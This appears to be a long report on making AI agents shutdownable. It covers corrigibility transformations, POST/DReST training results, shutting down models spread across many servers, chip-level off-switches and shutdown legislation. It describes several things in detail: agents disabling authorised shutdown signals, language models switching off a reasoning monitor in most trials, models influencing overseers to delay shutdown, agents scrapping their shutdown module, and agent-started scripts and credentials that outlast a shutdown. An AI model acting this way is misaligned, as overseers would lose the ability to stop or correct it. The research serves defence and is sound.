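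1. Let the agent refuse shutdown signals at no cost. Each of its choices now has two parts, which are what to do and whether to accept a signal that arrives while doing it.
2. For each thing it could do, estimate the reward it would expect under its original goal if it refused all signals.
3. Pay the agent that estimate as soon as it makes its choice, plus a small bonus δ if it chose to accept signals. The agent must care only about this immediate payment.

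Suppose the warehouse robot can earn 40 points by driving straight to the dock, past a desk where the supervisor stops it half the time. It could first disable the radio that carries her signal, which would cost 4 points' worth of time. With a bonus of 1 point, its options are worth:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight, refuse signals | 40 | 40 |
| Drive straight, accept signals | 20 | 41 |
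| Disable the radio, refuse signals | 36 | 36 |
| Disable the radio, accept signals | 36 | 37 |

Under its original goal, the robot drives straight and refuses to stop. If it couldn't refuse, it would disable the radio. Under the transformed goal, it still drives straight but accepts the signal.

The bonus can be tiny because the estimate is the same whether the robot accepts or refuses. If an error multiplies the original rewards by ten, the first two choices are worth 400 and 401, so the robot still accepts. A missing minus sign in the original goal or a mistaken belief about what the route will earn doesn't change this comparison either.

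Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has. The transformed agent accepts goal changes and shutdowns, even in the middle of an action. Until the first signal arrives, it performs as well as the original agent. The proof of equal performance assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has.

However, the bonus rewards the robot for accepting signals, not for keeping the module. Suppose the robot can gain a hundredth of a point by using the module's circuit board as a spare part. Scrapping the module and "accepting" signals that can no longer arrive is worth 41.01 points, while keeping the module is worth 41. The same small difference made utility indifference fail in Carey's game. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking signals when doing so doesn't lower its score, and says that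 designers must ensure that disruption lowers the score at least slightly.

In the earlier inequality, the transformation removes the part of *g* that comes from avoiding shutdown, so *r* + *c* only has to exceed the value of the module's parts. This helps because the parts are probably worth much less than freedom from shutdown, but an error could still inflate their value.

The method also conflicts with the idea of a last resort, because it lets the agent refuse signals, whereas a shutdown module must enforce every command. A designer could let the agent refuse ordinary requests but not the module's commands. But if the agent's estimates then accounted for the module stopping it, the agent would value driving past the desk less than disabling the radio, and its old incentive to disable the radio would return. To avoid this, the agent would have to estimate what would happen if it could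 refuse the module's commands, even though it never can. It might learn to make such estimates in simulation.

### Tests of the transformation

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated grid. An agent earned 32 points for reaching a goal, but had to cross a tile that sent an authorised shutdown signal 90% of the time. It could refuse the signal or go out of its way to press a button that disabled it. A second tile sent signals from an unauthorised source, which the agent was free to disable. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times, with these results when both tiles were active:

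| Training method | Accepted the shutdown | Disabled the authorised signal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| Refusal made impossible | 0% | 62.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 3.1% |

Since the signal came only 90% of the time, 89.1% is about as high as the figure could be. The fourth row shows a learned version of Carey's detour, in which agents that could not refuse a shutdown often prevented the signal.

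The third row is less informative about the incentive because its low figure mostly reflects the training. The large reward was 128 points, four times the reward for reaching the goal, so a perfect planner would have accepted the shutdown. The agents mostly failed to learn this, perhaps because they began with practice runs in which they always refused.

In a second grid, agents collected fruit and could receive a signal that changed which fruit they wanted. When fruit was plentiful, the acceptance rate was 97.7% with the transformation and 96.4% with a large reward for accepting. When fruit was scarce, the rates were 95.0% and 74.4%.

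Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each model was told to cheat on 64 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. A monitor read the model's reasoning and would block its code if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass without getting caught, and they knew how to switch off the monitor, they switched it off in 73.4% of cases. With a prompt meant to express the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1.0%. The models cheated about as often as before, so they were still pursuing the task.

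This result is weak evidence for the method, because the models were following a fairly direct instruction in the new prompt to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". Hudson acknowledges that applying the transformation in training would probably make the behaviour more robust, and proposes this as a further experiment.

To use the method in training, a designer would have to give the bonus the correct sign, make sure that "accept" refers to the signal that really stops the machine, and make the agent care only about immediate reward. If the agent learned to value later rewards too, it could again gain by avoiding shutdown.

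### Subagents and successors

A robot that keeps its own module can still build machines that lack one, and would then fail Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience.

Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking system might create helpers with other goals, for example to make the paperclips that will earn its shutdown. They expect it to build safe ones, because it would worry about a new system's behaviour for the same reasons that people do. This seems optimistic, because a shutdown-seeking system has reason to worry about a helper that might delay its shutdown, but no reason to worry about one that gets out of control afterwards.

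*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* requires every new agent to inherit the same five scores. The first agent therefore doesn't have to judge what would be safe, and the proof for many rounds relies on this requirement. But any mistakes in the scores are copied too. For example, if the first agent's deference score has the wrong sign, every agent it builds will have the same error.

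Hudson extends the transformation with a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, and lets the first agent refuse signals on behalf of the agents it creates, so that it loses nothing by making them corrigible. The penalty has to exceed the difference between the best and worst rewards the agent could expect. If those range from 0 to 40, a penalty of 41 is enough. If an error multiplies the rewards by ten, they range from 0 to 400, and 41 is no longer guaranteed to be enough. Unlike the basic method, the extension therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

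It also needs a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson doesn't try to define these in general, but suggests that for now the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Writing the robot's conveyor-belt program, which is ordinary code, would not be on the list.

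## Training agents to have no preference about how long they run

A small reward for keeping the module works only while the agent can't get a larger reward some other way. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between long and short runs, so that the rewards of running longer give them no reason to avoid shutdown.

POST stands for *preferences only between same-length trajectories*. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. A warehouse robot trained this way would rather deliver 30 parcels in an hour than 20, but it has no preference between 20 parcels in an hour and 300 in a day.

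Thornley intends this training as a third line of defence, for when designers have failed both to give the agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that stays on by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, while one that stays on by satisfying its user isn't. Run length is much simpler, because a clock can measure it.

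### Lacking a preference without being indifferent

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take the chocolate chips over plain mint. She isn't indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, because then adding the chips would have tipped the balance. A POST agent's choice between run lengths is like this, except that no improvement is ever large enough to tip it:

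| Options | Indifferent robot chooses | POST robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Short run worth 40, long run worth 40 | At random | At random |
| Short run worth 40, long run worth 40.01 | The long run | At random |
| Short run worth 40, long run worth 400 | The long run | At random |
| Long run worth 40, equally long run worth 40.01 | The better run | The better run |

Utility indifference requires the exact balance in the first row, and in Carey's game a hundredth of a point was enough to upset it. The POST robot doesn't depend on such a balance. If an error multiplies the value of long runs by ten, or a missing minus sign rewards the robot for crushing parcels, it may do terrible things during a run, but it still doesn't prefer a longer one.

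### Why the agent doesn't toss a coin over shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between run lengths wouldn't therefore resist shutdown half the time, because in the real world no action fixes the length of a run. The supervisor may change her mind if the agent allows a shutdown, or stop it anyway if it resists. Each action leaves some chance of every length, so the agent can compare the actions at each length separately.

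He also assumes that a competent agent won't use resources to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Similarly, a customer with no preference among ice cream flavors has no reason to pay the shop to bias the wheel that picks hers.

In Thornley's example, an agent wants only to make paperclips, and resisting shutdown takes effort that would have made one paperclip. The table shows how many it makes in total, with the probability of each outcome in brackets:

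| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after one step | 1 (90%) | 0 (10%) |
| Agent stops after two steps | 3 (10%) | 2 (90%) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists shutdown. The POST agent compares the options within each of the first two rows. Allowing shutdown is one paperclip better in both, so the agent allows it. Multiplying all the numbers by ten would not change either agent's choice. The argument requires only that resisting makes the result worse for at least one run length and better for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because the agent could have put the effort into its goal instead.

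Thornley discusses an exception in which the agent would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. It might then expect to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting now looks better in the second row, so the comparison no longer settles whether the agent would resist. Thornley replies that success with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would hardly try. In his example, such an attempt raises its chance of reaching the second step only from 10% to 10.01%. This is reassuring if the shutdown mechanism is hard to defeat, but very little effort might be enough if the robot could disconnect its module with one tug.

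An error in the prior could also break the argument. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any run length a probability of zero, because no evidence could then change that probability. But a last resort has to work even when the agent's prior is wrong. Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that it will run all day if it removes the module. In the robot's view, removing the module and keeping it then leave different run lengths possible, so it has no preference between them and might remove the module at random.

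Another worry is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs might adopt one after noticing that it can trade its way to a loss. It could swap a long run worth 41 points for a short run, then swap the short run for a long run worth 40, and end up a point worse off. Thornley answers that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any run worse than one it has already given up. Designers would have to train the agent to do this as well.

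### Training with DReST

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always picks whichever run length pays best. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, changed the reward to prevent this. Their method is called DReST, short for *discounted reward for same-length trajectories*. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, without being able to observe or remember which run lengths it chose before. For collecting a coin of value *c*, it receives

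λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current round, and *N* is the number of earlier rounds with the same run length. There are *k* possible lengths, so (*i* − 1)/*k* is how many times each would have come up in an even split. Dividing by *m*, the most the agent could collect at that length, puts long and short runs on the same scale.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen seven long runs and three short ones. An even split would be five of each. In the eleventh round, the program multiplies the reward for a long run by 0.9² = 0.81 and the reward for a short run by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23, so the short run is now the better choice.

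An agent that remembered its earlier rounds could alternate between long and short runs. Without that memory, it does best to choose between the two lengths at random with equal probability, then collect as much as it can in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one round does both.

### Neutrality and Usefulness in a small gridworld

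Thornley and colleagues measure the two halves of this behaviour separately. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*),

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two lengths, Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

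Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × (expected coins at length *l*) / (most possible at length *l*).

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use the same measures. In one of their gridworlds, which are simple mazes of square cells, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The most it can collect is a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 4 in a long one. Ignoring a small discount for delay, four possible policies score as follows:

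| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long, best coin | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Long 90% of the time, best coin | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Long 50% of the time, best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Long 50% of the time, but misses the coin in half its long runs | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

For the last policy, Usefulness is 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.75. The first three policies all score 1, although the third collects a quarter fewer coins than the first.

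### The gridworld experiments

In the main gridworld of the first study, a run lasted four steps, and pressing a button added four more. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with an ordinary reward and ten with DReST, for 131,072 rounds each. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and collected a coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and one worth 2 when they didn't. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

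The formula assumes that the trainer knows *m*, the most the agent could collect at each length, which nobody will know for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by *m* in another gridworld, where they kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 means that the agent chooses its less common length about 11% of the time.

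This tolerance arises because the discount compounds. Once the agent has chosen 22 more long runs than short ones, a coin worth 10 in a long run gives no more reward than a coin worth 1 in a short run, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. A smaller λ would tolerate larger errors. But if a programmer reversed the sign of the exponent, the agent would get more reward each time it repeated a run length, and training would give it the kind of preference that DReST is meant to prevent.

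The agents in the first study stored separate probabilities for every situation, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to new ones. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks, using two standard methods called PPO and A2C, and tested them in gridworlds they had not seen before. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
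| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents scored 11% higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents with PPO and 18% higher with A2C, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better in the training gridworlds, so the researchers suspect that choosing run lengths at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to them. Usefulness gives no credit for choosing a longer run, so these scores don't show that the DReST agents collected more coins in total.

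### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about collecting coins. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never chose a worse option. They then gave it 100 questions in which it could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. The DReST model did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward. The 47% result is weak evidence, because a model that had merely learned to choose at random would influence the overseer about 50% of the time.

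*Towards shutdownable agents: generalizing stochastic choice*, an expanded version of the work, reports a better test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After DReST training, both chose long and short runs about equally often on new kinds of task. Before training, Qwen had given long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama 78.9%.

The researchers then wrote 500 questions like Thornley's paperclip example, in which making an early shutdown less likely raised the expected score but lowered the score at every run length. A POST agent should never choose to make an early shutdown less likely in these cases.

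| | Before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen: questions where this was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama: average probability of influencing shutdown | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Llama: questions where this was the likeliest answer | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Random choice would have moved the averages towards 50%, so the models must have learned more than to choose at random. But 29.7% is still far from zero. Qwen would choose to pay to delay shutdown in about three answers out of ten if an operator let it sample its answers from its own probabilities, as language models often do. The rate would be below 1% if she always took the most likely answer.

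The researchers also asked questions where influencing shutdown improved the score at every run length, so a POST agent should choose to do it. Qwen usually did, but Llama tended not to. Llama may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which would be adequate for a shutdown module but isn't the rule that Thornley's proofs describe. The tests were all multiple-choice, and the researchers have not yet tested models doing long tasks on a computer.

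### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that a POST agent gives up large gains from running longer. He compares it to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for it, he would rather have kept the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent likewise does the best it can at each run length but ignores its power to choose a longer one.

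In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, this means the agent collects an average value of 3 instead of 4. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the agent would average 51. With an even split between two lengths, the agent never loses more than half of the maximum value, but with ten lengths it could lose up to 90%.

Thornley discusses a similar puzzle about paying a shady character to protect a parked car. Thornley replies that the reasoning fails there only because the owner still prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one after paying. A POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This shows that the agent is coherent, but Thorstad objects that people often have good reason to want the longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness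 differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness for this reason. They chose it because an agent that maximised total coins would have to prefer long runs.

The loss may be smaller outside gridworlds, where an agent rarely gets to choose its run length directly. Thornley argues that, with some further assumptions, a POST agent will maximise expected utility as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down. Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 in the next step if it is still running. The first plan earns $1 whether or not the agent reaches the next step, and the second earns $3 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Added across the two run lengths, the earnings are $2 for the first plan and $3 for the second, so the agent invests. Designers would have to train it to give a dollar the same weight at both lengths.

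The agent would still perform worse whenever it needed to maintain itself. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the warehouse robot won't spend time recharging just to keep going. The designers could instead count only shutdowns ordered by people as the end of a run. A flat battery would then mean hours without deliveries, so the robot would have a reason to recharge but still no reason to avoid the supervisor's command.

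### No reason to keep the module

POST gives the robot no reason to maintain its shutdown module. However long the run lasts, the robot does slightly better if it leaves the module's battery flat and uses the module's circuit board as a spare part. The reasoning that stops the robot from accepting a loss to avoid shutdown also leads it to take any small gain that happens to disable the module.

Thornley sets aside the question of repairing safety measures, but he discusses a similar accident, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. He suggests giving the agent several off switches, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. Extra switches would help in the factory case, but if every shutdown module contains a useful circuit board, the robot has a reason to take them all.

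The designer could add the small reward described in the previous section for keeping the module. With POST, as with Hudson's transformation, a small reward can be enough because it doesn't have to outweigh the gain from avoiding shutdown. But the robot must receive the reward however long it runs. If the reward came only at the end of a full shift, scrapping the module would still be better in shorter runs, and comparing the options length by length would no longer ensure that the robot keeps the module.

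The robot also has no reason to make the conveyor-belt program obey shutdown commands if doing so takes time at every run length. According to a reply posted with the expanded version, POST by itself guarantees nothing about subagents, but a POST agent that copied itself would produce more POST agents, and it wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice. Neither point makes the conveyor belts stop, since their program is ordinary code and not a copy of the robot.

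### Checking a trained network

Because Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, researchers can measure them directly, at least in the situations they test. In a gridworld, they can calculate Neutrality exactly. For a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probability that a language model gives to each answer. For a working robot, they would have to repeat the same situation many times. With two run lengths and 1,000 repetitions, they could estimate how often the robot chooses each length to within about 3 percentage points.

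A high Neutrality score would not be enough for a shutdown module, because the designer also needs to know whether the agent will give up reward to avoid shutdown and whether it will disable the module for a small gain. The tests on Qwen and Llama address the first question. To test the second, she could offer the agent a spare part taken from its own module. In some trials the part would be worth slightly more than the reward for keeping the module intact, and in others slightly less. The agent's choices would show how well the reward protects the module, though the agent might recognise the test and behave differently in ordinary use.

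Unlike harmlessness, neutrality has an exact formula. An engineer could use a verification tool to try to prove that, for every input in some range, a network gives each run length a probability between 10% and 90%. This might be feasible for networks as small as the aircraft advisers described earlier, but probably not for a leading language model.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making an agent satisfy POST reliably might be as hard as giving it the right goals, in which case POST would be a poor safeguard. They hope it will be easier, because the rule is simple and a trainer can easily observe the length of a run. They plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other rules carry over to new situations. Later training could also undo POST, since all the agents they trained with an ordinary reward settled on one run length in each gridworld. A designer would therefore need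 to repeat the tests after every update.

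## Shutting down a model that runs on many machines

The warehouse robot has one body, so a module that controls its motors can stop it. A language model's developer stores the model as *weights*, a large file of numbers, and loads copies onto thousands of servers. Customers' programs send text to those servers and act on the replies. A shutdown module on one server stops only the copy running there.

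### What has to stop

Suppose the warehouse company also uses a language model as a purchasing agent. At 10 a.m., the agent tells the company's bank to pay a supplier $50,000 at midnight. Five minutes later, the supervisor notices that the supplier doesn't exist and sends a shutdown command. The module blocks everything the agent tries to do from then on, but the bank still makes the payment at midnight.

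The module met its requirement, which covers only what the agent outputs after the command. To save the money, someone who knows about the order has to cancel it at the bank.

Several other things can also outlast the agent:

| What may still be active | How it can do harm | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Other running copies of the model | Another copy may be doing the same job | The developer or cloud provider stops every server running the model |
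| Programs the agent started | A script can pay an invoice every hour without consulting the model | Whoever runs the computer ends the script |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens | Any program with the bank token can order new payments | The bank cancels the token |
| Instructions already sent | The bank still has the midnight order | The company cancels the order |
| Training runs | Training may produce a new version with the same fault, and some models use real tools while they train | The developer halts the run |
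| Weights held by others | Someone can start the agent again elsewhere | The holder deletes them, or someone cuts off the holder's computers |

The supervisor has to be careful about the order of these steps. If the agent's token is the company's only access to the bank and she cancels it first, she can't withdraw the payment. If she wipes the agent's computer first, she may destroy the only record of what it sent. She therefore needs her own bank login and a log that the agent can't change. The gate that passes on the agent's commands is a good place to keep the log, because every payment order goes through it.

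The designer can also make credentials expire unless the gate renews them. If the bank token lasts an hour, it is useless by 11:05 at the latest, even if the supervisor forgets about it. The gate could also hold the payment order and send it to the bank at midnight only if nobody has stopped the agent. This works like the "continue" signal for the robot and has the same drawback, since a fault in the gate could delay the staff's wages.

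The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised organisations to prepare to halt AI agents rapidly, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The advice also covers human oversight, access controls and sandboxing, which means confining a program to a closed environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency published this interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should work out in advance how an agent might fail, and should log and audit what it does.

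Tight access controls would limit what the purchasing agent could order, and the supervisor could use a log to see what to cancel. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice. In May it had co-written *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) with agencies from four other countries, which suggests considering lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. For example, the warehouse company could pay its monthly rent by standing order instead of using an agent that it might later need to shut down.

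A shutdown that has to reach many machines is also likely to miss some. The module described earlier, if tested yearly, fails about once in 230 commands. If a developer installed one on each of 10,000 servers, about 44 would keep running after the command, and a single surviving copy of the model with the right credentials might be able to restart the others. The developer therefore needs a second method, such as disconnecting the servers from the network. If that method misses one server in a hundred, and its failures are unrelated to the modules' faults, the expected number of servers still running falls from 44 to less than 0.5.

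### Chips that need permission to keep running

A developer can disconnect servers only in buildings that it or a cooperating company controls. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a switch for chips that have been stolen or diverted to an unknown place. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that has no internet connection and sits behind shielding. The proposed chips would therefore stop by default and run only while they kept receiving permission.

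Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*. Every block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as routing data left or right, and keeps a counter of how much more work it may do. The counter works as follows:

1. When someone switches the chip on, the counter is at zero and the block refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
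3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then adds a fixed amount to the counter.
5. Each operation subtracts one. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. It has 128 bits, so the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁵. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

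Having so many blocks makes a stolen chip hard to unlock, because the thief has to defeat most of them without damaging neighboring circuits. Suppose a thief needs to bypass 1,000 blocks, and his method works 99% of the time on each but ruins the chip when it fails. His chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If someone broke the signature scheme, every block that used it would accept forged licences. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including one with no cryptography. In that design, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows at most half of the bits, so he has to guess about 25 of the next 50. That leaves 2²⁵ possibilities, or about 34 million. If the block allows one guess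 per second, trying them all takes about a year.

#### How quickly the chips would stop

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection. But an agent on those chips could keep working for days after the authoriser stopped issuing licences, so this switch could not be relied on to prevent a payment due at midnight. The counter measures operations, not hours, so a licence would last twice as long on a chip running at half speed. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but make accidental stops more likely.

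Cutting the power is faster, because the counter resets to zero when the chip restarts. Anyone who can interrupt the power, even briefly, can lock the chip until the authoriser issues a new licence.

The blocks don't detect which model a chip is running, so a regulator that withholds licences to stop one model also stops everything else on those chips, perhaps including a hospital's software. Petrie suggests that later versions could have licences for particular weights or tasks.

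#### Lost and stolen keys

If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, all the chips would stop as their counters ran out, and nobody could ever restart them. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

If someone stole the private key, they could sign as many licences as they liked. The owner couldn't fix this by changing the public key, because it is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided evenly among ten keys, a thief with one key could unlock only 100,000 of them.

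Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence. Suppose five regulators each hold a key, and a licence needs any three signatures. The regulators can lose two keys and still issue licences, and a thief with two keys can't forge a licence. But any three regulators can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If a licence needed only two signatures, shutting down the chips would take four refusals, but a thief would need only two keys to forge a licence. With a fixed number of regulators, requiring fewer signatures always makes the switch harder to misuse but easier to bypass.

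#### What remains to be built

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware enforcement of this kind as largely theoretical. According to Petrie, the leading chip designers would have to add the blocks to their products, and new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. Outsiders would have to inspect the design, the factories and the handling of the keys before they could trust the switch. A faulty block could also disable a chip that its owner was using legitimately. Data centres with no outside connection might object to sending out the random numbers, in case the same route could leak secrets. Petrie had earlier proposed a version in firmware, the software built into a chip. It would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat with a physical attack.

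Old chips without the switch would remain in use for years. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the switch, chips without it would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But the number of old chips might not fall, and a single copied model needs only a few to run.

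Cloud providers can already refuse service to a customer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as ready to use. Refusing service does not affect chips a company keeps in its own building, and a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

### Knowing that a stop is needed

None of these methods helps until someone knows there is something to stop. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI announced this the next day.

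Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent within a second of identifying them, it would have been a week too late to interrupt that activity. Faster detection would have helped, but the information was split between two companies. PYMNTS reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the breach about a week before OpenAI's announcement, so the victim knew of the problem before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Developers therefore need records that let them check quickly whether activity reported by an outsider came from one of their agents.

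Reporting deadlines do less to help, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A bill now before Congress would give companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August. With a 48-hour limit, it would have been due on 22 July, nine days after the activity ended.

### What laws and bills require

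Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or run critical infrastructure, to let a human overseer halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Like the emergency stop on a factory machine, this applies to one system in one use. Article 14 doesn't give a regulator the power to stop every copy of the underlying model. An agent that pays a warehouse's bills would probably not count as high-risk.

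California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The bill defined this as stopping training and all the copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill* reports his argument that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

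#### The federal bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the government as well as the developer decide whether to shut a model down. Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention credentials or instructions that an agent has already sent, so a company could stop its model completely and still leave the midnight payment in place.

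The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of economic damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would have to preserve the model's weights so that people could examine the model afterwards.

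The bill does not explicitly require the shutdown mechanism to be tested in advance. Officials would wait until a company reported that it had obeyed an order before checking that it had. A technical defect that breaks the rules doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report but a long time for a broken off switch. A company could discover during an emergency that its switch was broken, repair it three weeks later and might pay no penalty.

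The bill also may not have covered the July incident. It excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities at the time. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's systems were not. One of the models involved was also unreleased, while the bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary could change by rule which companies and AI systems the bill covers, but not the exclusion for testing.

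#### California's report and the bills that followed

Newsom changed his position after the incidents of 2026. In September, he asked state agencies how California could require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released their recommendations on 18 November.

The report goes further on testing than the federal bill does. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says developers would have to show they could shut down their models in an emergency. Wiblin, who supports the plan, adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that an independent evaluator would check each company's shutdown plan. The company would also have to search for ways the plan might fail, such as the model resisting shutdown, the model copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider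 getting into the shutdown controls.

The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan gives the fullest description of what would be shut down. Companies would work with cloud providers on procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, and independent experts would test these procedures regularly. The procedures would cover more of the purchasing agent's activity than the federal bill does, but someone would still have to cancel a halted agent's payment order.

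The developer would be responsible for acting first, but the state could order a shutdown if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They could therefore act before any harm had occurred. The federal bill requires an incident first, although some of the incidents it covers, such as a model hiding its abilities from a monitor, need not have hurt anyone.

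The four measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What must stop | Who may order it | Must anyone test the mechanism? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk system | The person overseeing it | No separate test, but the Act requires general testing | Adopted in 2024; high-risk duties not yet in application |
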